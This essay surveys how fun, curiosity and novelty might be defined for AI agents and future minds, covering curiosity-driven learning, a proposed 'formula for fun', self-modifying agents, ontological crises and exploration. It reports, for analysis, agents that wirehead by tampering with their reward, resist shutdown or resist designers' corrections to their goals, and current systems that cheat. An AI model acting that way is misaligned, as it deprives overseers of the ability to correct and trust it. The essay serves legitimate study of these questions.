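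Curiosity often works well as a reward. Burda and colleagues report in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) that two agents driven by curiosity learned to keep up rallies in the video game Pong, and that a simulated robot learned something like juggling. They also tested the old worry about noise by putting a television in a virtual maze and giving the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random.

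The experiment tested two ways of representing what the agent saw, each with and without the television. One was a fixed random network. The other learned features that helped it infer which action the agent had just taken, so it should have ignored a television that played by itself. The channel button removed that protection by making the noise depend on the agent's actions. The television drastically slowed learning with both methods, although agents that ran for long enough sometimes learned to reach the reward in the maze consistently.

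Burda and colleagues note that an agent can get stuck in the same way without true randomness if its learning algorithm is poor or it can see only part of its surroundings. An ordinary film might therefore hold a sufficiently limited agent's attention in the same way as a noisy television.

Another approach is to reward an agent for visiting places it has rarely been. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this reliably avoids noisy televisions in small grid worlds, but programmers can't count visits when nearly every situation is unique. They then have to estimate how familiar a new situation is from its resemblance to earlier ones. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, observe that the results then depend completely on how the programmer groups situations.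 If the programmer compares pixels, every frame of static is new, although they all look the same to a person.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber also object to compression progress, because an agent finds out how much progress it has made only after doing the work. They redefine interestingness as the progress an agent can expect to make in future. For any running time r, they consider the shortest program that can produce the data within r steps. As r increases, the length of that program falls in sudden drops, each a breakthrough. They prove that the chance of another drop shrinks exponentially as the gap since the last one grows, and they confirm the trend in experiments on three simple kinds of computer.

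An agent that followed this rule would soon give up on static. It would probably also ignore an encrypted stream it came across by chance, since no amount of early effort would produce a drop. But it would have no reason to ignore a device it had built itself, because it would know from experience that the key was coming.

### Asking a language model what is interesting

In *OMNI* (2023), Zhang and colleagues tried doing without a formula. The paper starts from the problem that an agent can learn endless tasks that aren't worth learning, and that nobody has defined "interesting", "worthwhile" or "novel" well enough to exclude them. Large language models are trained on a huge amount of human writing, so they may have picked up the human sense of these words. Zhang and colleagues therefore let a language model choose which of the learnable tasks an agent should practise.

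Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also invents the tasks and writes the code for the environments in which agents attempt them. For each new task, it finds the most similar ones in an archive and asks a language model whether the new one is interesting by comparison, for instance because it is surprising or worthwhile. This step was inspired by the way researchers check the literature before they publish. The language model in effect supplies a sameness rule, the standard for whether two experiences count as the same, and applies it case by case, so nobody has to write the rule down. But the system still needs some measure of similarity to choose which old tasks to show the model.

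Herrmann and Schmidhuber agree that this works in practice but doubt that it will keep working as agents become more capable. In their view, OMNI selects what a human would want to learn next, which may not be what would teach a machine the most. A language model also can't tell from its own internal state what it is about to understand. They think it may be unable to distinguish a promising direction from a dead end in subjects that no human has explored.

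The seriousness of the first criticism depends on what the system is for. Human taste may hold back a machine meant to improve itself as fast as possible, but designers who want a future that people would enjoy need human taste, and a measure better suited to the machine would be worse for that purpose. The criticism about unexplored subjects applies to both projects, because a good future would presumably contain pleasures that nobody has written about yet.

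### A Formula for Fun

Schmidhuber defines fun for a single learner, while *A Formula for Fun*, a 2026 LessWrong post that started as a joke, tries to define it for the whole future. The post assumes that philosophers have worked out what a truly good experience is, and treats fun as a field with a value for every being, place and moment. The remaining problem is how to combine those values into one number.

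Adding it all up favours vast populations whose members each have a sliver of fun. Counting the different kinds of fun is the option the author likes best, and compares to filling a glass. A third possibility is to measure how fast fun is growing. The proposed formula tries to keep what is attractive in each, with a term for each of these wishes:

- Count every joy, but give less weight to one that repeats what someone has already felt.
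- Leave no being in misery.
- Let some experiences, somewhere, be sublime.
- Reward a civilisation for expanding its capacity for new kinds of fun.
- Let no individual life be one long decline.
- Put a price on energy, since the reachable universe has only so much.

An outer layer handles uncertainty about ethics. It rates each possible plan by combining the plan's average score across rival theories of value with its score under the theories where it does worst.

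The author then looked for ways to break the formula, and found that an adversary who controlled only the sameness rule could ruin the future without changing any of these terms. A much simpler formula with invented numbers shows how. In it, an agent has 1,000 units of energy and loses a point for each unit it uses. A rich experience takes 10 units and is worth 20 points, while a faint one takes 1 unit and is worth 3. Only the first experience of each kind earns points.

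| Sameness rule | Agent's best plan | Energy used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse: every experience belongs to one of 5 kinds | 5 rich experiences | 50 | 50 |
| Middling: 80 kinds of rich experience, 1 kind of faint one | 80 rich, 1 faint | 801 | 802 |
| Fine: no two experiences are alike | 1,000 faint experiences | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Under the coarse rule, the agent creates five masterpieces and leaves 95 per cent of its energy unused, because nothing else would count as new. The post compares this to a tasteful museum in an otherwise empty universe. Under the fine rule, the discount for repetition never applies, so the agent fills the universe with faint experiences that nobody could tell apart.

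An incoherent rule is a third problem. If the rule compares each experience only with the one just before it, an agent can cycle through A, B and C forever and score each one as new. The crude model of boredom that let an agent alternate between two activities has the same fault. The post adds a fourth case, in which the rule counts easily produced differences as large ones, so the agent produces endless trivial variations and scores them as profound.

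### Repairs and objections

The author's first repair is to compare a new experience with the whole region of experiences that anyone has had so far. The first round of A, B and C then uses up their neighbourhood, and later rounds score nothing. This seems to stop the cycle, but someone still has to decide how large a neighbourhood is.

The second repair treats the sameness rule as a moral question about which the agent should be uncertain. A "lumper" thinks a thousand variations on a joy are basically one thing, while a "splitter" thinks each is precious, and a plan has to do reasonably well by both. This may not help much in the example above. The five masterpieces score 50 by either extreme rule. The plan with 80 rich experiences scores 802 by the fine rule but −701 by the coarse one, because only five experiences count but every experience uses energy. An agent that went by the lower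 score would build the museum. The post's formula combines the worst cases with an average, so the result would depend on how they are weighted. The author leaves open whether the futures acceptable to both sides would be "spacious or claustrophobic".

The third repair assigns value to the development of a lasting mind instead of to single experiences. The ten-thousandth child to learn to read then gets full credit for making real progress, while a mind created just to have a first sunrise gets almost none. This is the most appealing of the three repairs, and it fits the idea that a life is worth living for the one who lives it. But the author admits that an adversary could manufacture minds with fake histories of development. Each repair moved the failure to whichever part of the formula was least well defined. Instead of adding more terms, the author recommends writing down three or four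 notions of "the same experience" that people with real theories of value would endorse.

One commenter thought the approach was too narrow. Deontologists, virtue ethicists and people who care about the story of a life don't usually think of a good future as a total over points in space and time. Even a utilitarian might not, because the happiness of a galaxy-sized being needn't be the sum of the happiness of its parts. The emphasis on developing minds partly answers this objection, but only by moving away from the idea of a field.

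Another commenter doubted that any such formula could be correct, since values belong to individuals and nobody has a theory of which preferences are right. The author had claimed only to describe personal preferences. This is a fair defence, but it would be weaker if somebody wanted to apply the formula to everyone else.

A third objection was that the author had assumed away the difficult question, because once you have a measurable definition of fun, including how to add it up, you only need to get more of it. The adversary's tricks suggest that adding it up is difficult too. But the commenter may be right in another way, because it is hard to believe that philosophers could fully understand what makes an experience good without knowing whether repeating it would be just as good.

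### Whether a learned standard would do better

All these cases involve a sameness rule, even where nobody wrote one. Schmidhuber's agent counts an experience as new if it saves bits, so every fresh encryption key counts as new. The agent in front of the television counts anything it failed to predict as new. Both rules roughly match human judgement in ordinary surroundings, where surprising things often teach us something. They stop matching it when an agent can manufacture surprises, much as an incomplete proxy stops matching what people want once a powerful agent optimises it.

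A language model would probably pass the tests that the formulas failed. It would very likely classify a new batch of encrypted 1s as the same as the last thousand batches. But people have written about encrypted streams and noisy televisions for years, so these are easy cases for a model trained on human writing. Cases nobody has thought of are harder, and an agent searching for whatever the model rates most highly would tend to find them. Using the model to accept or reject one task at a time, as OMNI-EPIC does, seems safer than telling a powerful agent to maximise the model's approval.

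A standard learned from people also reflects their disagreements. The *Mario Kart* player and the *Final Fantasy* player would give different answers about whether another race was the same experience, and a model trained on both players' answers has to favour one or fall somewhere between them. The training data also come from people with ordinary lifespans, who mostly describe what interested them recently rather than what would still interest them after centuries.

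## How a mind that changes itself could keep or lose its sense of fun

An agent could learn a good standard of fun from people and later lose it by changing itself, though it might not want to. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people murdered and can foresee that he would murder them if he took it. The example comes from Yudkowsky, who says he wouldn't knowingly take such a pill himself. *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an article on the AI reference site Arbital, applies the same reasoning to a paperclip maximizer. The replaying mind would likewise refuse to be given a human sense of boredom.

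The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an agent has a strong reason to guard its utility function against change, and Bostrom's claim that an agent won't abandon its top goal builds on this argument. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against everything it used to want.

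Omohundro expects agents to protect their utility functions from change, with three exceptions. An agent might want its stored utility function to have the value zero, which would require changing the function. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its function that it never expects to use. And an agent in a conflict might give itself a real desire for revenge and let its enemies see it, so that they believe its threats. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) adds a kidnapping, in which a more powerful AI orders a paperclip maximizer to care about ecosystems instead. The maximizer should obey if that would lead to more paperclips than refusing.

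In each of these cases, the change serves the old goal. The second case is the most worrying for fun, because a mind that spent ten thousand years somewhere without snow might delete its love of skiing to save space.

### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Omohundro's argument assumes that an agent judges the future by its present goals and foresees how a change would affect its behaviour. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens when one of these assumptions fails. At each step, their agents act on the world and can also choose the utility function they will have at the next step. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less:

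Value of a plan = the expected sum, over future steps k = 0, 1, 2, …, of γ^k × utility at step k

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the agent cares about later steps. The agents differ in which utility function they put into the sum and in whose choices they expect to follow:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present function and assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
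- A realistic agent scores the future by its present function and predicts the choices its changed self would actually make.

("Hedonistic" is only a label, and the agent needn't feel anything.)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's utility function gives 1 to each day on which it makes a real discovery and 0 to every other day. If it works, it has a 60 per cent chance of a discovery each day. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, making a discovery every day forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and working every day forever has an expected value of 6. Tonight the agent can replace its function with one that gives 1 to every day. It would then have no reason to work, so suppose it would do nothing.

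| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent counts the ten days of perfect scores it would get after the change, even though it would make no discoveries. The ignorant agent expects to keep making discoveries after the change, so it has no reason to avoid the change and might make it by accident. Only the realistic agent recognizes that its successor would sit idle and that idleness is worth nothing under its current utility function.

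Everitt and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is an optimal policy in any situation. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so one of its optimal policies may be to damage its own circuits. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only make changes that leave its behaviour just as good by its original utility function, though it can still rewrite its code to run faster. In Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement leaves its utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues' theorem is stronger because it covers agents that break ties in any way.

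The paper's example is a program that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. After that, it may act only to stay switched on and stop anyone from changing the setting back, or it may not resist being switched off at all.

This is wireheading in the broad sense of producing the reward without the events it normally responds to. Everitt and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for an agent that leaves its goals alone and tampers with the evidence or reward reaching it, and their theorem doesn't rule out such tampering. A realistic chess program wouldn't rewrite its goal, but if that goal refers to the reward it receives, the program might alter the chessboard program to report wins. Omohundro makes a similar point about a chess robot with an internal register that counts its victories. If the robot's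 utility is the number in the register, it can just increase that number, but a false count is no use to it if its utility is the number of games it wins.

To keep its sense of fun, a mind needs to be realistic and to have a goal that refers to the world. But a realistic agent also resists correction. If its designers left novelty out of its utility function, it will try to stop them from adding it. An agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people enjoy may even want to switch off its own learning, because any later version of the function is a mistake by the standard of the current one. It could avoid this if its goal from the start were to pursue whatever people turn out to want. It would then learn more about that goal without changing it.

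### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that abandoning a goal doesn't make an agent fail to take the means to any goal it has.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* gives the example, slightly simplified here, of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She starts painting but doesn't press it. On the second day she leaves the wall half finished, but by then she no longer wants it blue. A critic in the paper's LessWrong discussion replies that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping the goal is a necessary means to it.

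Another reader pointed out that everything depends on whether an agent evaluates future states by the values it has now or by those it will have then, which is close to the difference between realistic and hedonistic agents. One of the authors replied that they weren't assuming the hedonistic kind. They don't predict that an AI would change its goals, and they accept that keeping a goal usually makes achieving it more likely. They claim only that an agent that gave up a goal would not be making an error.

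The critic seems right about goals that concern the world. The mother who pushes her son out of the path of a truck wants him to live, and she would still want that if she knew a drug was about to end her love for him. But tastes are often more like Williams's conditional desires. Someone who enjoys crosswords may want to do them only as long as they enjoy them. If they learn that the enjoyment will fade next year, they needn't be upset, and they can be realistic about the change and still let the taste go.

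The argument for goal preservation applies less strongly to fun than to paperclips. A paperclip maximizer wants paperclips to exist in the future even if it has stopped wanting them by then, so it has a reason to keep that goal. A person might lose interest in crosswords, then chess, then music, each without much regret, and be left with very little to enjoy. They would have a reason to stop this only if they also wanted, now, to have a life full of such things later, as most people probably do. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires has some bias towards preserving them, but this is far from a guarantee that it will.

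### Losing a goal without editing it

A mind can also lose a goal while its utility function stays the same. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its goal defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The goal hasn't changed, but it now refers to things that the agent's picture of the world doesn't contain.

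De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is a model of what exists. The agent can't plan until it has translated its goal into the new model. He suggests mapping states in the new model to states in the old one, so that the agent can score a new state by looking up the old state it corresponds to. A good map lets the agent use either model to reproduce the other's predictions. Where no single old state fits, the map assigns probabilities to old states.

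His test case is an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four places, then learns that it has five. A computer search, starting from random maps between the two corridors, found one that matched their ends and split the middle place of the new corridor almost evenly between the two inner places of the old one. This map preserved the agent's goal well, giving a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everywhere else.

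A different goal would have carried over less well. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same map would have given the new second place a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5, although the old goal had no partial successes. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it becomes too slow for large models, so it offers little immediate help with a goal like "real friendship".

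Much of what people mean by fun depends on words whose meaning could become unclear as a mind changes or learns more about itself. A person who wants to make discoveries themselves may later come to think that the self is a loose collection of processes, only some of which made the discovery. Two copies of one mind may or may not count as company for each other. Yudkowsky's conscious chess computer loses its fun only because it sees its own code run and finds every game the same.

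An agent could avoid the problem by defining its goal in terms of its own inputs, since those stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc dislikes this solution because a designer cares about the world, and the inputs are only a proxy for it. An agent with such a goal could also satisfy it completely in an experience machine, which would supply the right inputs whatever happened in the world.

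Humans go through these crises too, as De Blanc points out, and they often come out well. People who once thought that love came from an immaterial soul, and now think it comes from the brain, mostly go on loving their families. De Blanc proposes finding out how they do it. One possible answer is that they were attached to particular people, and the theory was never part of that attachment. Someone whose pleasure in prayer depended on a listener may have more trouble keeping that pleasure after they stop believing anyone is listening.

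### Minds that aren't built like utility functions

Humans are poorly equipped to protect their values the way a realistic agent does. They can't read their own utility function, if they have one, and they knowingly do things that change what they want, such as travelling, getting an education and starting a family. Even an agent that wants to keep its values may lack the skill. Arbital distinguishes between wanting stable preferences, which requires only understanding consequences, and succeeding at keeping them, which also requires some ability to change oneself safely, without which a mind can only be cautious.

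Yudkowsky gives two warnings about modifying one's own mind. In "Growing Up is Hard" he argues that the parts of a brain evolved to work together at roughly their present strengths, so enlarging one may disrupt the others. For example, a person who doubled their memory might have grudges that never faded. In "Changing Emotions" he considers a man who wants to become a woman in brain as well as body. This would require so many changes that Yudkowsky doubts whether the resulting woman would be the same person.

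*31 Laws of Fun* recommends small mental changes over large ones, partly because planning a large one means "outrunning your own imagination". It also recommends getting smarter slowly enough to absorb the new intelligence.

A person can also lose their tastes through a series of small changes. If each change kept 99 per cent of the person's tastes and brought a modest benefit, each might seem worthwhile, but after 500 changes less than 1 per cent of the original tastes would remain. A realistic agent would judge the whole series by its present values before taking the first step, whereas people usually judge each step by the values they have when they reach it.

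### Roko, Nesov and the digits of pi

In January 2009, a reader called Roko responded to Yudkowsky's index of the Fun Theory posts with an objection. He argued that if states of the universe are good only because people want them, then people can improve the universe only until their wants are satisfied. A human brain stores a finite amount of information about its preferences, and most of this is probably innate. Satisfying the preferences people have in common would produce something like Banks's Culture. After that, people would have to pick up new preferences from chance events in their surroundings. Roko found it hard to get excited about spending eternity satisfying wants he didn't yet have and would "generate at random".

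He tried to measure how much a person could ask for. A wish to understand all of science, know every great book and film, and fall in love with the most compatible person in the world took him about 330 characters, or roughly 330 bits at one bit per character. Carl Shulman, another reader, objected that this measure ignored the information already built into English and human concepts, such as what a listener must already know about love to understand "fall in love".

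Vladimir Nesov replied that a short description can determine far more than anyone can imagine. A formula for pi fits on a note and determines the ten-thousandth digit, even though finding that digit takes a long calculation. A person's values might likewise determine what would be good for them in a million years.

Roko gave two answers. The hundredth digit of pi barely affects its size, so the hundredth day after everyone got what they wanted might hardly matter either. And if the future did keep changing, much of it might depend on trivial things, such as someone's hormone levels when they made their wish. Nesov replied that each day could matter just as much when it came, and that calculating more digits doesn't make the result depend more on heat in the computer or the handwriting on the note.

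Nesov is right that limited information doesn't imply a limited future. But a short rule can also behave as Roko feared, turning a tiny difference at the start into a large one. One such rule takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by one minus itself, multiplies the result by four, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, the twelfth result is about 0.55. Starting from 0.3001, it is about 0.15. This rule is as brief and exact as a formula for pi. Whether human values behave like the formula for pi or like this rule depends on facts about people other than how much information a brain holds.

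Roko suspected that how people would change themselves depends on the person. People who like to fit in would settle down in worlds that suited them. Curious people would become increasingly strange, perhaps after seeing a flock of birds and wondering what it would be like to be a swarm. He made an exception for scientists, since the truth they seek should be the same however they approach it.

Roko may have been too quick to count chance as a defect. People often marry someone they met by accident, and the marriage isn't worth less because they could have met someone else. Roko also admitted that people got their preferences by absorbing noise. Chance can decide which friend, sport or science a person comes to love without changing how important it is to love something. It is more troubling if chance decides whether they still care about other people at all.

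### Growth and loss

A change of taste can't count as growth just because the person is pleased with it afterwards. Gandhi would be pleased with the pill once it had made him a murderer, and the digit-copiers are delighted with theirs. Requiring that the person would have agreed beforehand rules out both pills, but it also rules out too many other changes. A ten-year-old may be disgusted by the thought of kissing anyone, and many opera lovers would once have refused to become people who spend their evenings at the opera.

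Yudkowsky's 2004 essay "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" offers a standard between the two. A person's extrapolated volition is, roughly, what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished to be. He proposed it as a goal for a powerful AI, which would act where different people's extrapolated wishes agreed. Applied to one person's tastes, the standard treats a change as growth if a better-informed version of their earlier self would have welcomed it. The ten-year-old objects to kissing partly because he doesn't know what it is like, whereas Gandhi already understands what the murder pill would do.

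Extrapolation makes the rigid reading of "fun" easier to accept, because it holds fixed both a person's present standard and their present ways of correcting it. Critics doubt that extrapolation gives a single answer. A person could learn the same facts in different orders and end up loving different things, as Roko's curious people do. In the 1990s the philosopher David Sobel raised a related problem for theories that define a person's good as what they would want with full information. To compare two lives properly, someone would have to know what living each one is like, and living one may make it impossible to know what the other is like.

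It is also unclear which of a person's values should guide the correction. Readers of *31 Laws of Fun* debated this using Benjamin Franklin as an example. Yudkowsky had said that parts of our world would horrify Franklin because the world has improved. One reader asked how we know that, since those parts might horrify him because they are horrifying. Another answered that terminal values have hardly changed since the Enlightenment, and that what we call moral progress is mostly the lifting of taboos that got in their way. A third replied that the people who held those taboos probably thought of them as terminal values. If so, Franklin would see an extrapolation of himself that dropped his taboos as a loss, even though we would see it as growth.

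Another difficulty is that people want different things. Roko thought that a group would usually share fewer preferences than any one member has, so an AI that acted only on shared wishes might secure health and safety but leave most of fun alone. This could be an advantage, because according to Fun Theory a helper should leave people to run their own lives, and an AI with fewer wishes to act on would have less reason to interfere.

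People might also act on their present values in ways that prevent any further correction. Roko imagined believers who freely choose to have their minds altered so that they can't doubt God. They never regret it, because the change has removed their ability to do so. Someone might similarly remove their capacity for boredom. The Fun Theory reader who had planned to ask an AI for this no longer wanted it a couple of years later, but if the AI had done it at once, they would probably still be content with their choice. A sensible precaution is to wait before making any such change, or to make it reversible for a while and let somebody who hasn't changed look at the result.

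## Whether minds unlike ours would have fun anyway

Yudkowsky thinks human boredom is only one way to explore, which means trying things to find out how good they are, and not the most efficient way. He accepts that any agent has to balance exploring against exploiting, which means sticking with the best thing it has found. But he warns in *In Praise of Boredom* against concluding that every capable mind needs something like boredom. If every such mind did, losing ours would matter less, because a person who had removed theirs would soon need a replacement, and a future run by machines would contain plenty of novelty whatever the machines wanted.

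Evolution may have given our ancestors boredom to make them explore, but we now want novelty for its own sake, much as people enjoy sex while using birth control. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a paperclip maximizer to share this taste. At first, it would put a lot of resources into research on better ways to harvest stars and make paperclips. As improvements became harder to find, it would shift resources from research to manufacturing, always using the best method it knew. He wonders whether older people tolerate repetition better for a similar reason, since they have less time left to use what they discover.

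### Two slot machines

Suppose a gambler can play either of two slot machines. One pays out with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, but the gambler doesn't know which is which. Each pull of the worse machine costs a tenth of a payout on average. But a gambler who stops testing too early may settle on the wrong machine after an unlucky start.

In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out the least exploring that a reliable learner can get away with in the long run. For these machines, the number of times it tries the worse one in n pulls is roughly:

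Tries = ln(n) ÷ D, where D = 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.0204

D measures how much evidence each pull of the worse machine gives, on average, that it pays with probability 0.5 and not 0.6.

| Pulls | Tries of the worse machine | Share of all pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 680 | 0.07% |
| 1 billion | about 1,000 | 0.0001% |

The learner never completely stops exploring, but between the millionth pull and the billionth it tries the worse machine only about 340 times, or about once every three million pulls. A human gambler would have become bored with both machines long before then.

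One reader asked whether an AI could ever be sure that it had found the best possible moment to repeat. It can settle on a moment without being sure, once it judges that searching further would use up more value than it was likely to add.

The same reasoning applies to inventing new methods. Suppose a paperclip maximizer has a million tonnes of metal and each research project uses up 1,000 tonnes. The first project raises its output per tonne by 10 per cent, and each later one raises it by half as much as the one before. A project is worthwhile only if it raises output per tonne by more than about 0.1 per cent, so the maximizer stops after seven projects and turns the remaining 99.3 per cent of its metal into paperclips. With a thousand times as much metal, it would do only ten more projects. But if every project raised output per tonne by 1 per cent, the maximizer would use about 90 per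 cent of its million tonnes on research. Yudkowsky's prediction therefore depends on useful discoveries becoming scarce.

### Changing worlds and clever rivals

One critic on LessWrong argued that nearly any goal-directed system will develop boredom, because getting stuck in a loop is a common way to fail. In his example, an agent that mines gold wouldn't get bored with digging holes, but it would get bored with unprofitable research. Yudkowsky replied that the mathematics of exploring and exploiting doesn't produce anything like human boredom. The gold-mining example seems to support him, since the agent loses interest only in things that don't lead to gold, whereas people often get bored with work that pays well.

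The critics have a stronger case when the world keeps changing. Suppose that about once in every million pulls, the casino secretly improves the worse machine until it is better than the other by the same margin, and that the gambler needs 100 tries to notice. By testing the worse machine on one pull in a hundred, the gambler loses about 1,000 payouts per million pulls. The gambler then takes about 10,000 pulls to notice a change, which loses another 1,000. Testing more or less often would lose more overall. Over a billion pulls, the gambler tests the worse machine about ten million times, compared with the thousand tries that would have been enough in the stable casino.

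That is far more exploration, but it is the same test repeated ten million times. The changes would produce variety only if they brought new kinds of problems.

Competition might produce curiosity and affection in minds unlike ours. A reader of *Value is Fragile* argued that Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only for an agent with no competitors. The reader observed that spiders, sea urchins and most fish seem to tolerate extreme monotony, while parrots, dogs and cats suffer from it. The second group tends to live longer, have fewer offspring and face more varied surroundings, so they have to learn. If competition continued, the reader argued, only minds that kept learning could stay powerful. The reader concluded that it would be better to preserve the conditions that produce curiosity and affection than to write human values into a machine.

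The animal evidence is thin. The reader admits that all these animals are related, so they aren't independent examples, and that he identified most of the unbored ones by how little they move. Competition may also favour something much simpler than a curious mind. Another commenter pointed out that when programs compete for limited resources, a small program that copies itself quickly often beats the clever ones. Viruses and parasites thrive on Earth without any curiosity.

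Even intelligent competitors might run out of interesting things to do. According to the same commenter, weak players of a game have few coherent strategies, intermediate players have many, and near-perfect players converge on a few again. Computers have worked out perfect play for many chess endgames, and nobody can explain some of the moves except by saying that they win. The video game *Elden Ring* is meant to challenge even expert players for hours, but someone can finish it in under seven minutes by running through a few doors and twitching in place.

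The commenter's opponent, a mathematician, doubted that the universe has one best strategy the way a video game does, and suggested that filling it with paperclips might raise an endless series of mathematical problems that no single method can solve. The commenter replied that an agent can usually avoid such problems, and that a problem's existence doesn't make it worth solving. The mathematician conceded that a maximizer would be much less interesting if physics allowed a shortcut, but thought it would have to stay intelligent if other intelligent beings filled most of the space around it. Neither could know how many useful discoveries the universe contains.

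### Exploring without enjoying it

Another critic predicted that, if useful discoveries never run out, people could write far more interesting books about a paperclip maximizer's life than all the books written so far, because it would solve harder problems with much more computing power. The critic thought it somewhat likely that such a life would contain more of what humans value than all of human history so far. Yudkowsky answered that there might be nobody there to see it, and definitely nobody there to be happy about it.

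A mind can explore without wanting novelty for its own sake. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains produce motivation, compares boredom with the fear of heights. He thinks this fear is innate, rather than a result of falling being bad for almost any goal. People would have it even if they grew up somewhere it was no use to them. Similarly, he regards boredom as more or less directly a term in the brain's reward function, which makes it unpleasant whether or not it leads to anything useful.

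The person Byrnes was arguing with replied that people learn many of their fears. Children, for example, easily pick up a fear of snakes from others, but not of flowers. This person also wasn't worried about a humanlike AI that couldn't get bored, because they thought it would be too ineffective to take over the world. Byrnes tends to think the opposite. If he only wanted to make such an AI as capable as possible, he would give it boredom during its "childhood" and let the drive fade to zero. By then it would have learned more flexible ways to decide when to try something new.

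If Byrnes is right, the usefulness of exploration isn't very reassuring, because the most capable machines may be those that no longer get bored. But they might still get bored. The critic who imagined the books noted that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, represents the value of a promising position in much the same way as the value of a win. A learning system can therefore blur the difference between means and ends, as evolution did with us. A machine could come to value discovery for its own sake this way, and if it planned by its present values, it would have a reason to keep valuing it.

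A paperclip maximizer might still not enjoy anything. The same critic suggested that it would have signals that track its progress and influence the rest of its thinking, and that these might count as happiness, but allowed that some kinds of mind might work without them. Yudkowsky thinks that equating such signals with happiness is a factual mistake, and that nobody who knew what he knows about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, would make it. Some readers reasonably objected that he has never published this knowledge. Another reader defended a part of his argument that doesn't require it. People who don't understand experience guess at simple mechanisms, which tend to be useful to almost any agent, so early guesses will make experience look universal whether or not it is.

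Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar position in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their best guess is that human self-awareness is only one of the ways a mind can model itself. A machine might solve our problems without our kind of experience, just as submarines move through water without swimming as people do. They mention curiosity as a similar case.

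### What jdp expects of AI successors

In the forum post *Varieties of Doom*, jdp doubted whether von Neumann–Morgenstern utility could represent boredom, but was much more hopeful about machines. The post judges them by a standard taken from Yudkowsky. In January 2025, Daniel Faggella interviewed Yudkowsky for *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, an episode of The Trajectory, a podcast about what should come after humanity. According to jdp, Yudkowsky said that a good future would contain "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun". The post divides "fun" into parts drawn from *Value is Fragile* and estimates how likely AI successors are to meet the whole description.

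| Question about AI successors | jdp's probability |
|---|---|
| Would they be conscious? | 80% |
| Would there be separate minds to care about? | 90% |
| Would they care about each other, if they wanted fun? | 99% |
| Would they get bored? | 90% |
| Would they avoid wireheading? | 80% |
| Would they keep actively learning? | 90% |
| Would they feel that they had a will of their own? | 50%, not counted |

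jdp expects advanced AI to combine neural networks, which learn to represent the world, with a search through possible sequences of actions. Any consciousness would be in the networks, so a design that relied more on search would be less likely to be conscious. Language models can correctly answer questions about their own earlier intentions, and they claim to be conscious when researchers suppress their tendency to lie. jdp thinks this shows self-awareness but leaves open whether the models feel anything. The claims seem to be weak evidence of feeling, because the models learn from text full of people describing their own experiences. One reader added that a superintelligence that didn't value its own consciousness would eventually get rid of it.

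jdp argues that there would probably be separate minds, because signals between stars take so long that even a single mind would have to split up. The post cites video games as evidence that these minds would care about each other. People play games for hours with no prospect of money, status or a mate, so successful games show what people want for its own sake. Successors who wanted fun would want to have it together, and they would have to treat each other fairly enough to keep everyone playing.

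The figure of 99 per cent seems much too high. The post itself calls video games solitary, and a reader asked whether jdp was assuming that playing with others is more fun. Treating opponents well so that they keep playing also isn't the same as caring what happens to them after they stop.

Programs that predict the next word can get stuck in loops, because repeating a word makes them more likely to repeat it again. Designers therefore need a way to break these loops, and jdp thinks boredom may be much the same mechanism working over several timescales. But a mechanism that stops a machine from printing one word forever won't necessarily stop it from making paperclips forever. The post allows for this, conceding that we wouldn't value every version of boredom.

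jdp accepts that a clever planner that wants only reward will try to wirehead, which means taking control of whatever counts the reward. Humans could make plans to get heroin, but most have learned to be afraid of it. An agent might similarly learn not to cheat if it trained on long tasks in which cheating at one step ruined the whole plan. Current systems often cheat, so jdp thinks developers will have to solve the problem before they can build a generally useful agent.

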